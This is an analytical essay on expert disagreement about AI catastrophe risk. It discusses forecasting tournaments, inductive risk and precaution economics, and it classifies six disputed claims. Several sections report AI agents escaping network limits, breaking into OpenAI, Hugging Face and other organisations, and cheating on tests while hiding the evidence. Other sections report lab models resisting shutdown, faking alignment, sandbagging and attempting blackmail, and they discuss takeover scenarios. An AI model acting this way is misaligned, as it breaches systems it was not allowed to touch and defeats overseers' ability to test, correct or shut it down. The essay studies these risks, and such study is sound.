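The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to test whether careful argument would bring estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute published the results in 2023.

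It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts. For long-range questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting what the others will say. It counted AI as causing a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and as causing extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
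|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few people changed their minds, although the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they would not face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants gave a simpler explanation for the stalemate in comments on the institute's announcement of the results, describing slow replies, hasty notes and too little time. Readers of the announcement also noticed that 51%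 of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

When the institute later checked the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

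| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

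Short-run accuracy did not distinguish people who rated AI risk high from those who rated it low. Its correlations with beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that track records can't yet show whose estimates to trust, but not their view that, if anyone's estimates count, the superforecasters' should count for more.

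Hickman suggests trusting people less if the pace of AI keeps surprising them. The experts did better on that test, but all four results in the table came from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one success than to four. Someone can also be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will kill people. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some about AI's effects on the economy.

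### How much evidence a precaution needs

The two groups' median probabilities for extinction differed by a factor of about eight, but when the institute asked how to divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

People can also agree on a number and disagree about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Campaigners demand a halt to AI development because of smaller probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of about 10–25% while their companies continue to develop AI. Whether a precaution is justified is therefore a separate question from whether the probability is open.

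Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, given how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

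Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the claim that the hypothesis has that probability.

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a more concrete answer, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes a false alarm more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger. Someone has to make choices like these before anyone can calculate a probability. A forecaster faces much the same choice when deciding whether an ambiguous test result from an AI system is a warning sign.

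Douglas does not think values can take the place of evidence. The harm a chemical would do is a reason to act on weaker evidence that it is dangerous, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. For the same reason, a claim can be momentous in Tillson's sense and still be open.

The five experts from the pooling example can show how a precaution might be justified before they agree on the probability. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. Independent testing of AI systems would cost $2.5 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 5% to 4.5%. A long pause in development would cost $2.5 trillion and halve the chance.

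An expert who puts the chance at p expects testing to prevent p × 0.1 × $50 trillion in losses, and a pause to prevent p × 0.5 × $50 trillion.

| Expert's probability | Expected loss prevented by testing | Worth $2.5 billion? | Expected loss prevented by a pause | Worth $2.5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | Yes | $25 billion | No |
| 1% | $50 billion | Yes | $250 billion | No |
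| 5% | $250 billion | Yes | $1.25 trillion | No |
| 20% | $1 trillion | Yes | $5 trillion | Yes |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion | Yes | $12.5 trillion | Yes |

Testing is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.05%. All five put it higher than that, so all five should support testing. If no reasonable estimate is lower than theirs, and everyone accepts the other figures, the case for testing is settled even though the probability is open. A pause is worth its cost only if the chance is above 10%, and the five disagree about whether it is, so whether to pause is an open question. The mean of their estimates is above 10% but the median is not, so a regulator who combined them would reach a different decision depending on which one they used.

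Testing is the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since it makes sense across a wide range of estimates. But it would hardly satisfy the expert who said 50%, because that expert would still put the chance of a catastrophe at 45%.

The other figures matter as much as the probability. If testing cut the chance by only a hundredth, the expert who said 0.1% should oppose it. If a pause made a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason not to pause. The size of the loss depends partly on values. Someone who cares about all the people who would never be born might count extinction as a hundred times worse than a $50 trillion loss. For her, a pause that halved the chance of extinction would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.1%. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero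 would justify any cost, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) would avoid the need for a probability by applying the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this principle, officials who can't assign probabilities give special weight to the worst case, which would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of the danger. But officials would still have to decide which worst cases to take seriously, because the same reasoning would otherwise justify regulating against alien invasions.

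If officials did so by asking whether the chance was above some threshold, they would face a problem that *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises about precautions for AI systems that might be sentient. Officials who can't tell which side of the threshold a risk falls on don't know whether to apply the rule. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.05% would avoid this problem, since all five experts put the chance above it. With a threshold of 10%, the officials would again have to choose between the mean and the median.

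## Which claims about AI catastrophe are open and which are settled

People who argue about the dangers of AI are often arguing about different things. One has in mind a break-in at a real company, and another the end of the human species. Six claims come up repeatedly, and the evidence for them differs enormously:

1. AI agents have acted on real outside systems without authorisation.
2. Developers have no method that guarantees advanced systems will act as intended.
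3. AI will exceed humans at nearly all tasks within ten years.
4. Such systems would probably end humanity or permanently disempower it.
5. The chance of this is zero, or close to one.
6. AI development should slow down.

Whether a claim counts as open or settled can depend on whether it is judged by the social criterion, the epistemic criterion or expert agreement. Nobody seems to have polled people on most of these exact claims, so some of the classifications rely on each side's public statements.

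### Have AI agents acted without authorisation?

An *AI agent* is a system that can plan and carry out a task with little or no human help, using tools such as a web browser. Between May and July 2026, the AI company OpenAI trained and tested agents in cybersecurity. The agents got round limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The United Nations General Assembly set up this panel in 2025 to assess the science of AI.

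Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so neither company was simply repeating the other. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

Critics of the panel accept that the break-in happened. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to how the panel describes it. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, if a company gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and doesn't enforce the rules, the system will take harmful shortcuts, and the company is to blame.

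The panel says the agents pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence (quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). Both descriptions can be true. If a bank pays its staff for every account they open, some of them may open fake ones, which the bank rewards but never asked for.

It is less clear why the agents did it. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, while the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes them as looking for the answers.

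Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems like these agents have intentions. Tucker and colleagues say it is well known that they don't, and so think it is a mistake to read any motive into what the agents wrote. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that at least one of the three thinks current language models really do have beliefs, desires and intentions. We don't have to resolve this dispute to know that the agents broke in, because a system can do that without intentions, just as a computer virus can wipe a hospital's records without wanting anything.

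The claim is settled under the epistemic criterion, and both the panel and its critics accept it. People dispute whom to blame and what the incident shows about later systems.

### Can anyone guarantee how advanced systems will act?

In its first general report, published in July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, for example, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that no expert could promise the most advanced systems would do as they were told.

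This agreement meets Miller's standards fairly well. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, including an executive at Google DeepMind, which has no obvious interest in publicizing that its products are hard to control. Ressa said the panel reported only findings with broad scientific consensus, although members did not have to endorse every point. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and real incidents, several of which companies disclosed after the panel finished its report.

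In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Over 100 experts contributed to their report, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have both criticised the evidence for extreme risks. But the two reports are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more scientists worked on both.

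It is much harder to guarantee how a system will behave if it can recognise tests. Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If real use resembles the tests, the company can be about 95% confident that the system fails less than 3 times in 10,000. But if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, the company has learned almost nothing about real use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

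An engineer might point out that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of any complicated machine, and that people fly even though planes sometimes crash. This is a good reason not to panic about the lack of a guarantee for AI, but it doesn't make the claim false. Airlines also have records of millions of flights, and the next plane works much like the last one, whereas AI developers release systems that differ from earlier ones in ways they can't fully predict.

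The objection has more force against the panel's stronger claim that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Reliability comes in degrees, and experts have not agreed how much is enough. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an October 2026 editorial by Bloomberg's editors in The Korea Times, says that newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety tests and that companies could have prevented the recent incidents with known security practices.

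The panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic security, but it doubts that making systems more competent will solve the problem. A more competent system makes fewer random mistakes, but if it is pursuing the wrong goal, it is also better at reaching that goal. It is settled that no method gives a guarantee, but it is still open how reliable the existing methods are.

### Will AI exceed humans at nearly all tasks within ten years?

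METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The UN panel reproduces figures in which the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. A combined score on about 40 other tests rose 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards.

Going from tasks that take a person eight hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. If the trend continued, that would take roughly three years at the faster rate and four and a half at the slower one.

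The calculation assumes that the trend will continue. METR's tasks are in software and research, where it is relatively easy to check whether a system has succeeded, but "nearly all tasks" also includes nursing, plumbing and settling a quarrel between neighbours. The panel says that AI systems still have trouble interacting with the physical world, and that shortages of energy and high-quality data are slowing progress. In February Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

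This claim doesn't depend on answering a more philosophical objection, that intelligence isn't a single quantity and so it makes no sense to call a machine more intelligent than people in general. Even if that is right, a machine could still be better than people at law, cookery and chess, each judged separately.

In the surveys, the median expert expects machines this capable around 2047 or 2050, which is too late for the claim to be true. But those medians are compatible with a substantial chance before 2037, and forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of progress. The evidence doesn't support a confident yes or no, so the question is open under all three criteria.

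### Would such systems probably destroy or disempower humanity?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here means extinction, near-extinction, or domination so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. The argument covers any such outcome in the next few thousand years.

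Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think one of the premises is false. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways this could happen, which they call *survival stories*, and a challenge to each.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving quickly, with a great deal of talent and money behind it |
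| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, though each country would gain by continuing |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources, and people's plans to control AI, would bring its goals into conflict with ours |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them |

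The claim that such systems would *probably* destroy or disempower humanity assumes that they exist, so its probability doesn't depend on the two plateaus. It is the chance that alignment fails multiplied by the chance that oversight then fails too. It exceeds 50% only if those two chances average more than about 71%. Someone who gives each a 70% chance of failing gets 49%, and someone who gives each 50% gets 25%.

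Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. They do not claim to have shown that a disaster is probable. They also say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. That is fair to a sceptic who says the danger is negligible, but someone who says a disaster is probable must also explain why both alignment and oversight would fail.

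Rory Svarc, one of several philosophers who wrote replies, points out that a conflict of goals need not end in destruction, since countries compete for power but seldom wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries often hold back because they fear retaliation, and people could not credibly threaten machines far more powerful than themselves. Their answer seems right for machines that would otherwise attack. But Svarc also suggests that a powerful system might care at least a little about human welfare, and people have reasons besides fear for leaving weaker people alone.

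Svarc also questions the evidence for misalignment. Cappelen and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models schemed to avoid oversight, pretended to have accepted new values, hid their abilities or tried to blackmail a supervisor to prevent a shutdown. These results show that current training methods can produce systems that resist control, but not how often this would happen outside such tests or whether a much more capable system would go as far as destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the theoretical case is unfinished. J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that some standard arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about a machine's goals.

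Leonard Dung objects that there may be more than four survival stories. Humanity might also survive because there are many powerful AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the others. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated probability of disaster too high, so he thinks the method gives only an upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but think the error is probably small. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter. This comparison makes the method seem more reliable than it is, because people are familiar with missed parties but have never seen a species share its planet with machines much more powerful than itself.

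It is also unclear whether many powerful systems would be safer than one. Suppose half of them were aligned. If the two halves bargained, people might keep about half the world's resources, which most of us would prefer to a coin toss between everything and extinction. If they fought, or if the misaligned half could easily kill everyone first, the aligned half might not save anyone.

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that competition with AI might leave people alive but permanently badly off, which the original definition doesn't count as destruction. She adds that the harm might build up gradually, as in a financial crisis, so that no single advance in AI looks dangerous enough to stop. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time frame already allows for gradual harm, and that machines competing for resources would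 have little reason to stop at impoverishing people. The second reply assumes that the machines would take everything they could, which Svarc disputes.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether the combined chance is above or below 50%, so the claim is open. Experts also disagree about it, and few have defended separate estimates for alignment and oversight.

### Is the chance zero, or close to one?

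Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are nearly certain that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause one. They hope a ban will prevent anyone from building it. Huang's estimate presumably covers every possible future, while theirs covers only those in which such an AI is built, so the two positions are not exact opposites.

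One fair way to test both is to ask how likely alignment failure and oversight failure would each have to be if extremely powerful systems existed. The table assumes the two chances are equal.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Chance that each safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

The total can be exactly zero only if at least one safeguard is certain to work, or if a technical plateau or a ban is certain. Nobody has grounds for certainty about any of these. Agents have already got round their restrictions, and no developer has a method that guarantees control. Huang's 0%, taken literally, is therefore contrary to reason. If he only means that the chance is tiny, his claim is open.

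An estimate of 99% requires almost complete confidence that alignment will fail and that oversight will then fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares's best defence is that people can sometimes be sure of an outcome without knowing the details. Someone with one lottery ticket can't say which numbers will come up, but she can be nearly certain that hers won't. If only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and developers can't choose which goals an AI ends up with, disaster would be almost inevitable.

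But developers don't pick goals at random, the way a lottery draws numbers. They train systems on human writing, reward some behaviour, and discard many systems that behave badly. The incidents of 2026 show that these methods sometimes fail, but nobody knows how often they would fail in much more capable systems. The public evidence therefore doesn't support near-certainty either, though an argument could in principle justify it, which isn't true of a probability of exactly zero.

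### Should development slow down?

The word "should" makes this partly a question of value, but people also disagree about what a slowdown would do. Suppose a two-year slowdown would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4% but delay medical treatments that would have saved ten million people. With eight billion people alive, a one-percentage-point reduction means 80 million fewer expected deaths, so someone who only counts expected deaths would favor the slowdown.

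No experiment would show how much we should sacrifice to reduce a disputed risk. A doctor might accept every figure and still refuse to let ten million patients die for a small reduction, while someone who cares a great deal about future generations might accept a much larger sacrifice.

Two people who both count expected deaths can also disagree. If one of them thinks a rival country would not slow down, she may expect a slowdown to cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. That would prevent eight million expected deaths, fewer than the ten million the delay would cause. Their dispute is about international politics, and evidence could in principle settle it.

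The factual part has some evidence on both sides. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that one country's ban would stop other countries, which would have a strong economic reason to continue. They also say that unrest over automation has usually delayed technology without stopping it. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of English textile mills, although New Jersey still doesn't let drivers pump their own petrol. Going slower would also delay benefits. The UN panel notes that over three million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

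However, waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to irreversible harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk, and the risk that acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, as the *evidence dilemma*. They don't recommend which risk to take.

The claim is also vague because it could cover very different measures. OpenAI slowed its own releases when it withheld its latest model in September 2026. Someone could sensibly support that but oppose getting every developer in the world to stop training larger systems, which would be far harder. Bloomberg's editors want outside audits, disclosure of incidents, clearer liability and more testing, and they accept some risk for the sake of progress. Whether progress justifies that risk is a value judgement.

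Whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI work is an open question, and it is also debated in politics. Over half the AI researchers in one small survey wanted to slow or stop it, but they have no special authority on diplomacy or on how to weigh present patients against future people.

### The verdicts together

| Claim | Social criterion | Epistemic criterion | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
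| AI agents have acted on outside systems without authorisation | Hardly disputed | Settled: true | Settled: critics of the UN panel accept it too |
| No method guarantees that advanced systems will act as intended | Disputed mainly over its importance | Settled: true | Broad agreement on the UN panel |
| AI will exceed humans at nearly all tasks within ten years | Controversial | Open | Divided, with median forecasts later than that |
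| Such systems would probably end or disempower humanity | Controversial | Open | Divided |
| The chance is exactly zero | Controversial | Settled: false | Most give a higher figure |
| The chance is close to one | Controversial | More than the evidence supports | Most give a much lower figure |
| Development should slow down | Controversial | Open on both facts and values | No single group of experts is qualified to say |

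The social criterion puts the last five rows in the same category, even though the evidence rules out a risk of exactly zero and does not settle the ten-year forecast.

### Arguments from the disagreement itself

A lack of expert consensus that AI will cause a catastrophe is reassuring only if most experts think a catastrophe is very unlikely. If engineers split evenly over whether a bridge would hold, there would be no consensus that it would fall, but nobody should drive across it. Bloomberg's editors are right that grim AI scenarios are "far from an expert consensus", but this is not enough to support the sense of perspective they offer it as a reason for.

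The editors say that many technical analyses have found extinction threats barely plausible. That would be a better argument, but they don't name any of these analyses. Their policies, which include outside audits, are more cautious than the argument suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw almost the opposite conclusion in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies their book. They say disagreement this deep is a sign of an immature field. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are outspoken about the danger and Yann LeCun is dismissive. By contrast, they say, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe.

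The comparison isn't quite fair, because it concerns what would happen if countries used a weapon. A closer parallel to the present dispute is physicists' years of disagreement about whether anyone could build a practical hydrogen bomb. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares have a good point about why an immature science is more worrying in AI than in nuclear physics. Nobody could have built a nuclear bomb without understanding how it worked, so physicists' confusion would have prevented the danger. Developers, however, can train a powerful AI system without understanding its inner workings.

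Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments. Their diagnosis that the study of AI is at the stage of alchemy also counts against their own confidence, because it is hard to see how anyone at that stage could be nearly certain what AI research will produce.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a different complaint in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said that the position of people who predict disaster isn't scientific, because they offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong. But the claim that AI will never destroy humanity can't be tested either.

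Parts of the case for concern are testable. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. If capable agents had reliably stayed within their restrictions, that would have been evidence against the warnings. Instead, all three conditions occurred together in a real system.

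Andreessen's complaint is stronger against people who count every result in their favour. They call an agent dangerous if it breaks the rules and say it is pretending if it obeys them. Some systems do recognise tests, so suspecting pretence isn't always an evasion. But anyone who takes this view should say in advance what would lower her estimate of the risk. For example, she might name a method for detecting hidden goals and agree to be less worried if it kept finding goals that researchers had planted and found none in ordinary systems.

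Bengio recommends separating what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that he said this in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The advice is good, and the panel mostly follows it. The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

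Even so, readers can mistake a finding about what nobody can guarantee for a prediction. In July, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm (*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, The Straits Times). That is true, but it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 50% or one in a thousand. Extrapolation can settle a question when it rests on a well-tested theory, as it does when astronomers predict the date of an eclipse. Forecasts about AI are open because people have no such theory to extrapolate from.

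### Hype and denial

Tucker and colleagues suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening stories, because a company that reports its model's startling behaviour also advertises the model's power and makes a security failure look like a scientific mystery. Bloomberg's editors mention that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a regulatory filing. Such a warning might attract investors or frighten them, and companies have legal reasons to list even risks they consider remote.

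People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Organisations that warn of extinction depend on donors who take the threat seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Critics who want more attention for present harms compete with those who warn of extinction for money and influence.

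If Huang would say the risk was zero whether or not it was, his saying so is no more evidence than the agreement of Goldman's disciples. The same goes for a company that would warn of catastrophe whether or not it expected one. But OpenAI's account of the break-in is believable despite its interests, because Hugging Face and METR also examined what happened.

Both sides also sometimes misreport what experts think, which is how Ceccarelli recognises a manufactured controversy. Saying that AI developers in general expect extinction by 2030 exaggerates the agreement on one side, and saying that serious scientists have dismissed the danger exaggerates it on the other, though people may say either sincerely. Counting publications would not correct these impressions, because critics of the focus on existential risk have mostly written for the media, and academics have paid their arguments much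 less attention, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

Tucker and colleagues argue that governments can hold companies liable for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face without relying on a contested story about catastrophe or deciding who is exaggerating. This works well for harms that a company can pay for. The panel points out that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Someone who thinks such losses are a serious possibility will want precautions that take effect before the harm, and will have to argue about the claims that are still open to justify the more expensive ones.
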